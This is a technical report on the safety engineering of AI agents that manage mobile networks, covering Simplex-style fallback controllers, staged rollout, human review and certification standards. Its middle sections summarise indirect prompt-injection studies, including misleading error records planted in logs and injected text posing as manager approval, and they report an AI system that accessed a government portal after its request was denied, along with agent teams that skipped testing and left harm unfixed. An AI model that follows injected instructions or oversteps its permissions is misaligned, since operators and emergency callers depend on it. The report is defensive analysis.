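Fixed limits on individual settings do not account for the state of the whole system. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced but unproven controller runs the system while a monitor checks its state. If the system gets too close to the edge of its safe region, the monitor switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. This controller can perform much worse than the advanced one because it only has to keep the system safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first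 proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them while the systems ran. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Lui Sha's 2001 version as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Automatic train protection works on a similar principle. A driver controls the train, and a computer on board applies the brakes if the train gets too close to the end of the track it may use. At a constant speed v, the computer must start braking when:

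remaining distance = v² ÷ (2a) + v × t

Here a is the deceleration the brakes can achieve and t is the delay before they take effect. A train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), with a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared and a delay of 2 seconds, needs 1,000 + 80 = 1,080 metres to stop.

| What engineers must prove | Train | Mobile network with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe region: the simple controller can keep the system safe from any state in it | Speeds and distances from which the brakes can stop the train in time | Loads and settings from which conventional programs can keep emergency calls working |
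| Switching rule: the monitor acts before the system leaves that region, whatever the advanced controller does | Brake at 1,080 metres | Withdraw the agent's settings while the network still has spare capacity |
| Time to switch: the change of control always finishes soon enough | 2 seconds | Time to detect the problem, restore the settings and let phones reconnect |

An error in the safe region can be dangerous or merely wasteful. If wet rails reduce the deceleration to 0.7, the train needs 1,223 metres to stop and overruns by 143 metres. If engineers cautiously assume 0.6, the computer brakes at 1,413 metres, which is 333 metres too early on a dry day. The ORR, Britain's rail regulator, describes both errors in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025). If staff enter too high a braking capability, the system can't supervise the train safely. If they enter one that is too low, trains brake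 early and the line carries fewer of them.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this waste for a mobile robot that follows a path. They work out safe regions for different conditions in advance, and the robot selects the ones that apply as it moves. It can also choose between several verified controllers, which leaves the advanced controller more room to operate. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average, but a proof has to use the worst case, which was 4.13 milliseconds.

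Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also describe shielding, in which a program blocks or modifies a single unsafe action and leaves the advanced controller in charge. They would replace the controller only in more serious cases, such as when the conditions assumed in the safety proof no longer hold. They also warn that a threshold engineers set by testing is not a formal guarantee. Most thresholds in a mobile network would be of this kind, because no equation predicts the load on a cell as reliably as the formula above predicts a train's braking distance.

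Designs that borrow from Simplex don't automatically inherit its guarantees. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests whether industrial advice from language models is acceptable, uses an independent program to judge each proposal but does not claim the formal safety of a verified Simplex system. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar check to changes in cloud infrastructure. It notes that run-time protection is usually used to keep continuous controllers within formal limits, whereas its own assurance about the meaning of a change remains probabilistic. Many of a network agent's actions, such as replacing a routing filter, are more like these infrastructure changes than continuous control.

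### Why a safe state is easier to define for a train

Engineers design railway signalling to stop trains when it fails. A stationary train is normally safe until staff resolve the problem, and whether a moving train can stop in time depends largely on its speed, its braking ability and the distance available. After such a stop, however, ORR explains that railways usually turn to "degraded" working, in which staff follow procedures to get trains moving again, with few engineering controls to catch their mistakes. A controller that often stopped trains needlessly would make them spend more time in this less safe mode.

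A telephone network can't stop when its agent fails, so it needs a simpler way to carry calls. A good fallback is a fixed set of settings that engineers have tested under heavy load, with every cell on. This wastes energy but should keep emergency calls working in most conditions. Disconnecting the agent and letting conventional programs continue with the current settings is riskier, because those settings can be wrong for the next few hours. For example, if the agent switches off half the cells overnight to save energy and then fails at 6 a.m., those cells will still be off in the morning rush hour.

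Switching off a base station is sometimes the safer choice, as in ACMA's rule for base stations that have lost their core network. But phones still take time to move to another network. iTnews' *Feds and telcos tell customers 000 camp-on delays can last up to a minute* reported that callers should hang up if an emergency call doesn't connect within about five seconds, then try again and stay on the line for up to 60 seconds. The move to another network can also fail. TelSoc's *News and Events* quotes the review of the Optus outage as calling the failure of emergency calls to move to other networks "most troubling", and possibly a problem for the whole industry. In places with only one network, phones have nothing to switch to. An operator therefore can't assume that shutting down its own cells is always safe.

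### Staged rollout and rollback

An operator can limit the damage by applying a change to a small part of the network and extending it only if nothing goes wrong. In the running example, a harmful change cuts off 1% of customers. Exposing only 0.1% at first raises the tolerable rate of harmful changes from 4.8 to 48 in 100,000, provided the operator detects every harmful change at that stage. The table shows what happens if some go undetected and reach the full 1%, with every outage still lasting 30 minutes.

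| Harmful changes missed at the first stage | Highest tolerable rate, per 100,000 changes | Harmful changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 175 |
| 5% | 33 | 121 |
| 20% | 17 | 63 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 32 |

Some failures are hard to see when a change reaches only a small group of customers. On a network with 10 million customers, 0.1% is 10,000 people, who together make less than one emergency call an hour. An operator that relied on real calls would have to wait almost four hours for a 95% chance that at least one person in the group had tried to make one. Normal calls kept connecting during the Optus outage, so a rollback program that monitored only those calls would not have reversed the change. According to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, the company first heard of the problem from a customer who phoned its contact centre. The operator needs automatic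 test calls to the emergency service from every area that a change affects.

It also matters which customers receive changes first. At the higher tolerable rate, the agent could make 175 harmful changes a year. If the same 0.1% of customers always received changes first, they would lose about 87 hours of service a year while the network as a whole still met five nines. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites, updates one of its systems for non-paying customers first. A mobile operator could hardly justify giving one group of customers less reliable access to emergency calls. It could instead rotate the first group and choose cells whose neighbours cover the same area.

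Cloudflare's experience suggests that configuration changes need the same care as new software. After two worldwide outages in late 2025, the company built a system that releases most of these changes gradually, monitors their effects and automatically reverses them if they cause problems. If a program can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. Cloudflare expects that, with these measures, a repeat of the November failure would affect only a small percentage of its traffic.

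Staging is harder when an agent makes changes quickly. The Cloudflare system that starts with non-paying customers had a little over 50 deployments in one week, or about seven a day. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a day and each needs an hour of observation, about 42 are under observation at any moment. When something goes wrong, a program may be unable to identify which change caused it, just as Rogers' engineers were. The operator can limit each area to one change at a time, or have the program reverse every recent change there. Staging also does little for adjustments to a single cell, which are already as small as they can be. It is most useful for changes to a policy that covers many cells.

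If automatic rollback also shortened each outage from 30 minutes to 3, the tolerable rate would rise tenfold again, to about one harmful change in 208. However, undoing a change doesn't always restore service immediately. After AT&T's staff reversed their change, reconnecting phones prolonged the outage by about ten hours. An operator should measure how long recovery takes after a rollback and reconnect customers in groups.

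Some harm, such as a missed emergency call, can't be undone. A change that cuts the management connection to a router also blocks the command that would reverse it, so some routers have a timer that restores the old configuration unless an engineer confirms the new one within a few minutes. Deletions need a different protection, because a rollback program can only restore what still exists. During the AWS outage, the automation deleted the plan that was in use and then couldn't repair the directory. The agent should therefore mark old data for removal, and a separate program should delete it days later. If neither a timer nor a copy can make a change reversible, as with some software upgrades, the agent shouldn't have permission to make it.

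Staff also need a way to reach the network when the agent or its changes have damaged the usual route. Cloudflare had protected its tools with services that ran on its own network, so an outage could lock out the engineers who had to fix it. It has since set up backup access for 18 important services and practised with more than 200 staff.

### Human approval

Many proposals rely on a person to approve the agent's changes. An engineer who spends six hours of a shift on reviews, at three minutes each, can check 120 changes. Checking 1,000 changes a day would require three engineers on duty around the clock, or about 15 full-time staff. One engineer reviewing all 1,000 in those six hours would have about 22 seconds for each change.

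If the agent only just met its budget without reviewers, about one in 21,000 of these changes would be harmful. Each engineer would see a harmful change once every 174 shifts, which is most of a working year. An engineer who approved every change without reading it would be right 99.995% of the time.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are bad at supervising automation. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. But people can't stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't practise. When they have to step in, the situation is usually abnormal and demands more skill than routine work. Clicking "approve" demands even less attention than keeping a log, and Bainbridge observed that operators can write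 down numbers in a log without noticing what they are.

Experiments support Bainbridge's concern. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Network engineers with time to investigate might do better, but those with 22 seconds per change probably wouldn't.

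CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of operational technology unless a person is in the loop. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed and lose the skills to run equipment manually. Both points are sound, but an operator can act on both only if reviewers have few enough decisions to think about each one. CISA also suggests training staff to compare the AI's output with independent instruments, so that reviewers don't have to rely only on the AI's own explanation.

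Railways have dealt with similar problems for longer. ORR reports that combining signallers' workstations in a control centre has sometimes created an unmanageable workload, and that the industry still lacks a good way to measure mental effort. The quality of a person's approval also depends on the information in front of them. At Hockham Road in 2016, a shift supervisor failed to notice an approaching train and gave a tractor permission to cross the line, which led to a collision. ORR lists a display with too little overview of the area among the causes.

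The more promising design requires approval only for changes that could do serious damage. If 20 of the 1,000 daily changes affect more than one cell, a reviewer can spend 15 minutes on each and finish in five hours. Guardrails and automatic rollback then have to protect against mistakes in the other 980. Bilal and colleagues separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, so an agent can prepare a far-reaching change but cannot apply it.

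Risk ratings are a poor guide to which changes are serious. TelSoc notes that Optus's disastrous firewall upgrade, like Rogers' change, had been assessed as low-risk. A program outside the agent should select changes for review by how much of the network they affect, and include any that touch emergency calls. It also has to count changes together, because otherwise an agent could make the same adjustment to 500 cells, one at a time, and change a whole region's network without anyone reviewing it.

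An operator can also measure how well its reviewers perform. Some airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon to test the staff who watch the screen. A network operator could do the same by adding known harmful changes to the review queue and having a program block them from being applied. If a reviewer had one test per shift and caught 29 in a row, the operator could be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least 90% of changes like these. Reviewers would also see harmful changes more often, which should help them stay alert.

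### Written reasoning as a record

Elkael and colleagues count transparency among AgentRAN's main benefits, because "all agent reasoning is auditable". After an outage, an auditor needs to know what the agent measured, what it changed and why. Ordinary software can record the measurements and changes for any controller. A1GENT, for example, logs the old and new values, source, reason and time of each accepted adjustment to its policies.

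AgentRAN's claim is strongest for the messages between agents. The manager agent controls the scheduling agent through written instructions. If an instruction left out the camera's minimum of 30 Mbit/s, the auditor could see exactly where the mistake arose, because that instruction is what the scheduling agent received.

The explanation an agent writes for its own decision is weaker evidence. The same model produces both the explanation and the setting, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons led to the setting. An agent might cite the camera's data rate when it was repeating a pattern from its recent decisions. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is a less complete record of how newer models reach their answers. CISA considers it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are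 good enough for operational technology, although regulators may require an audit trail.

The agent also writes too much for anyone to read routinely. If it explains each of its 1,000 daily changes in 150 words, reading the explanations would take about ten hours. At the same length, an agent that makes a decision every second would write about 13 million words a day. In practice, people would read the explanations only after something had gone wrong or when a program had flagged a suspicious decision.

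An engineer can test whether a stated reason was the real one by replaying the decision. Suppose the agent wrote that it cut the broadband cap because the camera was receiving only 25 Mbit/s. Because the model's answers vary, the engineer runs the same version 100 times with the original inputs and 100 times with only the camera's data rate changed, to 40 Mbit/s. If the agent cuts the cap 90 times in the original case and 88 times in the altered one, the camera's data rate had little effect on the decision.

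## Attacks, model updates and shared failures

In the running example, the verifier raises the tolerable rate of harmful proposals a hundredfold and the staged rollout raises it tenfold. If an operator with both could multiply these benefits, the agent could make 4.8 harmful proposals in 100, or 48 a day, instead of 4.8 in 100,000, and still meet five nines.

This works only if the two protections fail independently. Suppose the agent proposes a change that breaks emergency calls but not ordinary ones. If the engineers never thought of such a fault, the verifier has no rule against it and the rollout program monitors only ordinary calls, so the change gets past both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. If c is the share of harmful proposals that defeat both:

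highest tolerable rate = 4.8 in 100,000 ÷ [c + (1 − c) × 0.01 × 0.1]

Here 0.01 is the share of other harmful proposals that the verifier misses, and 0.1 is the share of harm that remains after staging. If c is 5%, the bracket is 0.051 and the limit is about 9.4 in 10,000, which is roughly fifty times stricter.

| Harmful proposals that defeat both | Highest tolerable rate, per 100,000 proposals | Harmful proposals a day |
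|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 2,400 | 24 |
| 1% | 437 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 94 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 24 | 0.2 |

At 5%, improving either protection barely raises the limit. If the verifier missed one in 10,000 of the other harmful proposals instead of one in 100, the limit would rise from 9.4 to 9.6 in 10,000. The operator gains far more by finding out what could defeat both protections together.

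### Instructions hidden in operational data

An agent that diagnoses faults reads logs, tickets and alerts, and outsiders can write some of that text. A customer's complaint goes into a ticket, and a faulty request from a device may appear in an error log. The model receives this text in the same form as its instructions, so it may follow a command hidden in it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

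*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can plant misleading error records in a system without access to it or any knowledge of its design. The records can work without commands, by suggesting a plausible but wrong cause for a fault and a harmful repair that the agent then chooses itself. These attacks evaded general-purpose filters from Microsoft and Meta.

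*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant measurements for networks. It tested three small models on 80 network tasks each, with malicious text in a ticket, log or similar record. Some of the text was crude, and some imitated a manager's approval or an emergency procedure. The tools were simulated, and the researchers counted how often the system took an unsafe action.

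| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Warnings in the prompt, in three versions | 18.3% to 25.6% |
| Second check by the same model | 10.0% |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% |
| Program that checks approval records | 0 of 240 |

The ban also stopped every legitimate change, while the program in the last row allowed them all. The program compares the proposed tool, device and settings with an approved change request and checks that the maintenance window is open. Text in a ticket can't create an approval, so the program's zero follows from its design, as long as attackers can't alter the approval records.

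The second check used the same model as the agent, so it tests for shared weaknesses, although the checker never saw the malicious text. Unsafe actions fell from 96% to 29% with Qwen2.5 and from 59% to zero with Llama 3.1. The model that was easiest to mislead was also the worst checker. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but an operator shouldn't count a second copy of the agent's model as independent protection.

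Larger and newer models resist prompt injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, but also that OpenAI had admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

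The results also depend heavily on the task. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), malicious text in industrial documents succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials overall and in 64.0% of the predictive maintenance trials. *LogJack* (2026) tested instructions in cloud logs. In that study's "passive" condition, Llama 3.3 70B ran the instructions 30.0% of the time, while the rates for the other models were close to zero.

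Even a 0.2% success rate per attempt is a poor basis for an error budget, because attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. This somewhat overstates the risk, since independence would predict at least one success in 15 attempts 3.0% of the time, compared with the observed 2.0%. But attackers can also find an input that works and reuse it, so the failure rate in ordinary operation is weak evidence of how the agent behaves under attack.

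Nobody can approve each of the agent's 1,000 daily changes, so the operator would have to issue standing approvals, such as permission to adjust the handover settings of certain cells within a given range. An attacker could still steer the agent within that range. Giving the agent less text helps, and an agent that only tunes cells can work from numbers alone. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that removes user-supplied text from telemetry, reasoning that engineers rarely need it to diagnose a fault. The defence blocked the researchers' attacks without making the agent less effective.

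False numbers can still mislead the agent, and Bilal and colleagues list compromised operational evidence among the threats to such systems. If the agent, the simulator that checks its proposals and the rollback program all rely on the same false load measurements, they can all fail together. At least one of them should have its own source of data, such as test calls.

Permission checks outside the model are also useful when there is no attacker. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal even though its initial request was denied.

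### When the supplier changes the model

When a supplier replaces the model, the operator's earlier tests no longer apply, and the change in behaviour can be large. When Shayoni and colleagues marked the untrusted text and told the models to treat it only as evidence, Llama 3.1 took an unsafe action in 1.25% of attacks and Qwen2.5 in 48.75%. An operator that switched from Llama 3.1 to Qwen2.5 with the same prompt would have had 39 times as many unsafe actions under these attacks.

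These models come from different developers, and successive versions from one developer are probably more alike. A new version may be better on average, as Opus 5 was at resisting attacks, but it may still make new mistakes in a particular network, so the operator has to repeat its tests.

Models can change faster than operators can test them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the competition published in March 2026, and by July Opus 5 was replacing Opus 4.8. The two-month test in the running example would fit between some releases, but the 1.7-year test for an agent that may use only a tenth of the budget would take too long unless the operator ran much of it in simulators.

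An operator can pin the model, which means staying on one exact version. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the contract has to guarantee access to that version and require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. Running the model on the operator's own computers is safer, but its known weaknesses, including vulnerabilities to attack, remain until the operator has tested a replacement. Pinning also doesn't stop the network from changing. CISA warns of model drift, a loss of accuracy when input data differs from the training data, so a major equipment upgrade requires new tests even if the model stays the same.

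To detect unannounced changes, a program could replay 200 recorded situations every day and compare the agent's decisions with its usual ones. If an update changed 2% of decisions, the daily replay would have a 98% chance of including at least one changed decision. If it changed only 0.1%, the chance would be 18%. The program can alert the operator to stop and retest, but finding no changes doesn't show that an update is harmless.

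### One model in many networks

When many sites run the same agent, they build up test evidence quickly, but they also share its faults. Suppose an operator divides its network into 100 areas, each with 1% of customers and its own copy of the agent. A software update creates an unfamiliar condition everywhere, and every copy responds with the same harmful change. If each area is down for 30 minutes, the average customer loses 30 minutes of service, the same as if the areas had failed on 100 different days.

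In practice, the simultaneous failure would be worse because staff can't repair everything at once. If they can restore ten areas at a time, and each group takes 30 minutes, the last customers wait five hours. The average wait is 165 minutes, equal to about 31 years of the five-nines allowance. The error-budget formula doesn't account for this delay if the operator measured outage lengths when only one area was down.

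If two operators use the same model, a shared mistake can also leave neither network able to carry the other's emergency calls. Two networks that are each available 99.999% of the time and fail independently are both down for about 0.003 seconds a year. If 1% of each network's downtime comes from a mistake that affects both at the same moment, that rises to about 3 seconds a year. This is an average, and the downtime would probably come as one long outage after many years without any.

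Using models from different suppliers helps, but it doesn't make failures independent. In the competition, some attack strategies worked against several families of models and transferred across 21 of the 41 behaviours tested. Different models may learn from much the same public manuals and repeat the manuals' errors. Operators can also introduce new versions of the model in stages, a few sites at a time, which is cheaper.

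### Teams that check less than a single agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of models behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks, although developers had trained each model to behave well. An operator who uses several agents may therefore find that they don't catch one another's mistakes.

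Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers that ran on the same model.

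With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than 5 for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or of a team on a different task, to predict how a team will behave.

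The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents, and when they noticed harm, they were less likely to fix it if it lay outside their own assignment. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the models. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing harm and attempting a repair, the difference was 4 points. The explanation was weaker for the news task.

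Reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The safety lead was one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The document alone made agents somewhat more cautious but did not make them test more.

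All five models were from Anthropic's Claude family, and none of the tasks involved a network, but AgentRAN divides its work in a similar way. In such a system, one agent could be responsible for emergency calls and have permission to block the other agents' changes. A conventional program that tests the combined result before every change would be even better, because it doesn't depend on an agent deciding to test.

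### A controller that needs the network it repairs

If an agent runs in a remote data centre, its measurements and commands may travel over the network it controls. A broken link can then cut off the agent just when it is needed, as happened to Rogers' engineers when their repair network failed along with the central routers. The agent can also cut itself off by changing a route that its commands use.

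Yearly availability does not show whether a cloud-hosted agent will be reachable during a network emergency. A cloud service with 99.9% availability is down for almost nine hours a year, which does little harm if conventional programs keep the network running in the meantime. But if half of the network's serious outages also cut the connection to the cloud, an operator that counted on the agent to shorten outages should expect that benefit in only the other half.

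CISA advises operators to ask whether a supplier's product can run on their own premises, or without continuous access to the internet or the supplier's cloud. It also recommends a failsafe that returns each process to conventional automation or manual control, and procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI system when it fails. A local copy of the model doesn't depend on the cloud, but it needs backup power and a route to the equipment that doesn't pass through the routers it may have to repair. Operators can test these arrangements by disconnecting the agent, including at busy times.

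### Matching defences to causes

| Defence | Cause it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verifier, with its own rules, data and approval records | Hidden instructions, and mistakes that agents share | Harm that breaks no rule |
| Pinned model version | Changes by the supplier | Known weaknesses, and withdrawal of a hosted model |
| Retesting after changes to the model, prompt, tools or network | Changes by the supplier, and model drift | Situations missing from the tests |
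| Different models and staggered updates | The same mistake at many sites | Weaknesses common to several models |
| Local fallback with tested settings | Loss of the cloud or the model | Bad settings that nobody notices |
| Independent access path | Dependence on the damaged network | The agent's own mistakes |

An operator can estimate how often its protections fail together by sending known harmful changes through all of them in a test network. If none of about 300 changes defeats both the verifier and the staged rollout, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 1% of changes of that kind would. The agent could then make about four harmful proposals a day instead of 48. People who did not write the verifier's rules should choose the test changes, and some of them should try to mislead the agent as an attacker would.

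## Certification and rules on AI

An agent that stays within its error budget in every test may still need outside approval before anyone can connect it to a railway or a chemical plant. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* describes the review that such industries require. Independent assessors, often from an outside company, read a sample of the main documents, such as the hazard analysis and safety requirements, and question the engineers about their methods. In the process industry, one review is mandatory before start-up, and others follow at regular intervals during operation.

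Much of a certification review concerns how engineers developed the software, because tests alone can't demonstrate the lowest failure rates. The standards regulate how people specify, design and change software because mistakes in that work, rather than wear, cause it to fail.

### What IEC 61508 requires of software

Lundteigen gives the example of a requirement that software shut down a reactor when the pressure is too high. The design documents break this into steps in which the controller reads a particular pressure transmitter through a numbered channel, checks the reading against the limit, and sends a command to a particular valve. An assessor can trace the requirement to the code and the test that covers it, or start from the code and find the requirement it serves.

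A language model has no such trail. Its developers can write in the prompt that it must never switch off a cell carrying an emergency call, but its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, none of which implements that instruction. The last column of the table below is mostly based on ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which examines how each software measure in IEC 61508 applies to AI.

| Requirement | Ordinary program | Language model |
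|---|---|---|
| Trace each requirement to code and tests | Engineers can point to the lines and the test | Training data replace the specification, and no weight belongs to one requirement |
| Design that people can analyse | Reviewers can read the logic and prove some of its properties | Reviewers can analyse the software that runs the model, but hardly the model itself |
| Tests by coverage | Tools show which lines and branches the tests have run | One prompt runs nearly all the code |
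| Controlled changes | Engineers work out what a change affects and retest it | Retraining or a new prompt can affect any behaviour |

Test coverage is the clearest difference. If a program closes a valve when the pressure is high or someone presses a stop button, testers can show that they have run every line and taken every branch. ISO/IEC note that deep neural networks typically have no such branches. A language model puts every prompt through largely the same multiplications and additions, so a single test can run nearly all the code and still reveal almost nothing about how the model would respond to another prompt.

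Changes to a model are a problem because engineers can't separate its protections from one another. In an ordinary safety program, they usually design the measure against each hazard so that they can test it on its own. When they add training examples to protect a model against one hazard, they can't isolate the effect of those examples, and the model may respond less well to another hazard.

According to ISO/IEC, simulation, stress testing, version control and black-box testing apply to AI as much as to other software. The libraries that run a model can also meet the standard in the usual way, so the difficulty is limited to the trained model.

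IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for fault correction above SIL 1. Engineers sometimes summarise this as advice against AI altogether. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, for example, reports more broadly that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1. The entry dates from 2010, long before today's language models, and is under review. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended if they can justify it. The main difficulty is justifying it, because they have no agreed argument to follow. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by a German commission on workplace safety standards while TR 5469 was still a draft, found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508.

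For some equipment, IEC 61508 allows simpler rules on backup hardware if the manufacturer can document extensive use. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida that this should mean 30 million operating hours in at least ten applications. A thousand devices running continuously would take 3.4 years to reach that figure, and a software upgrade can invalidate the record. If the same figure applied to an agent whose supplier replaced the model every year, about 3,400 identical copies would have to run continuously to reach it before each replacement.

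### Railways and aircraft

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, mentions machine learning explicitly. A draft amendment of April 2026, available through iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would add guidance on AI without changing the technical requirements. It lists four problems that engineers can't yet be confident of solving:

- obtaining training data that cover enough of the situations that will occur
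- verifying software whose structure nobody can analyse
- confirming that the model has learned the right function
- protecting the model from small, deliberate changes to its input

The committee considers AI standards for safety-critical uses too immature to justify looser rules. Comments on the draft closed in June 2026, and publication is planned for April 2027.

The amendment is more permissive about development tools. It explains that the table restricting AI covers the design of software that runs on the railway, and does not apply directly to support tools or to producing source code. A signalling company could therefore use a language model to draft code, tests or documents. It would need to record the model's version and plan how to reproduce the results if a cloud supplier changed or withdrew the tool. The code would still have to meet the same requirements as human-written code.

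Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. It grades software by the worst effect of a failure, from Level A, where the failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. Developers must trace requirements to code in both directions, and remove or justify code that no requirement calls for. A general-purpose language model would do badly on this point alone, because it has abilities that an aircraft doesn't need, such as writing poems and translating Portuguese, and nobody can cleanly remove them.

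Level A also has the strictest coverage rule. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose software allows reverse thrust if the pilot has pulled the lever, and either the wheels carry weight or they are spinning. Four tests are enough:

| Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
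| No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of the lever. Comparing the first and third shows the effect of weight, and comparing the last two shows the effect of spinning. Engineers can derive these tests because someone wrote the decision down as three conditions. A language model might use the same three facts, but engineers would have no written decision from which to derive the tests.

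EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed a partial substitute called learning assurance. Developers document where their training data came from, show that the data cover the conditions of use, and measure how the trained model performs on new data. EASA's 2024 concept paper applies this to machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, if developers freeze the model before approval. The paper anticipates restrictions on the two most critical levels of software. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07.

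Learning assurance suits narrow models better than language models. For a model that recognises runways in camera images, a developer can list the relevant weather, lighting and types of runway, then collect pictures of each. Nobody can write such a list for a model that has learned from a large part of the internet, and suppliers rarely disclose the training data in enough detail for anyone to check it.

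### Three places for AI in a safety system

Whether an assessor can accept AI depends heavily on what engineers use it for. TR 5469 covers three cases: AI that performs a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop a safety function.

In one of the report's examples, a robot carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network estimates distances from camera images, and the robot stops if something is too close. The network is part of the safety function, so its developers have to specify what it must detect and how accurately, and then show statistically that it meets that specification. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that how engineers can verify machine-learning components in safety-critical uses is an open question.

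If a conventional laser scanner stopped the robot instead, a neural network could still steer it, and the assessor could concentrate on the scanner. A language model could also write part of the scanner's software, and engineers would check that code before installing it. Both arrangements are easier to certify because the assessor mainly needs evidence about a conventional device or program, not proof that the AI always makes the right decision.

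ISO/IEC refine the three cases into usage levels. The examples in the last column apply them to language models.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system in operation | Decides when a train must brake |
| B | Used only in development | Writes code for the braking system |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Runs a pump whose pressure limiter may have to step in |
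| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Answers staff's questions on a separate computer |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and for Class III nobody knows which methods would be sufficient. Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. A language model that makes open-ended decisions probably belongs in Class III, where the report's example table gives an established route only at level D.

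KAN reasonably objects that the scheme's classes depend on whether the technology can comply with present or future standards, not on its own features, so putting a language model in Class III mostly restates the problem. The usage levels also ignore the size of the risk. An agent that adjusts one cell could have the same level as one that reroutes a whole country's calls.

An AI controller still affects the risk of an accident when a conventional safety function protects against its errors. Suppose a pressure limiter fails at most once in every 100 times that it has to act. If a conventional controller lets the pressure get too high once in ten years, the limiter will fail to prevent an accident about once in 1,000 years. If a language model lets the pressure get too high once a year, the same limiter will fail to prevent an accident about once in 100 years. Engineers can avoid relying on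 the model by designing the limiter as if it will have to act constantly. They also have to leave the AI enough freedom to be useful. ISO/IEC warn that simple limits on its output can be so tight that the system merely imitates the limiter.

Under DO-178C, developers have to qualify a tool only if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. The simplest way to use a language model as a development tool is therefore to put the code it generates through every normal check, as if an unknown programmer had written it. These checks take up much of the time the model saves, and the same model shouldn't write both the code and its tests.

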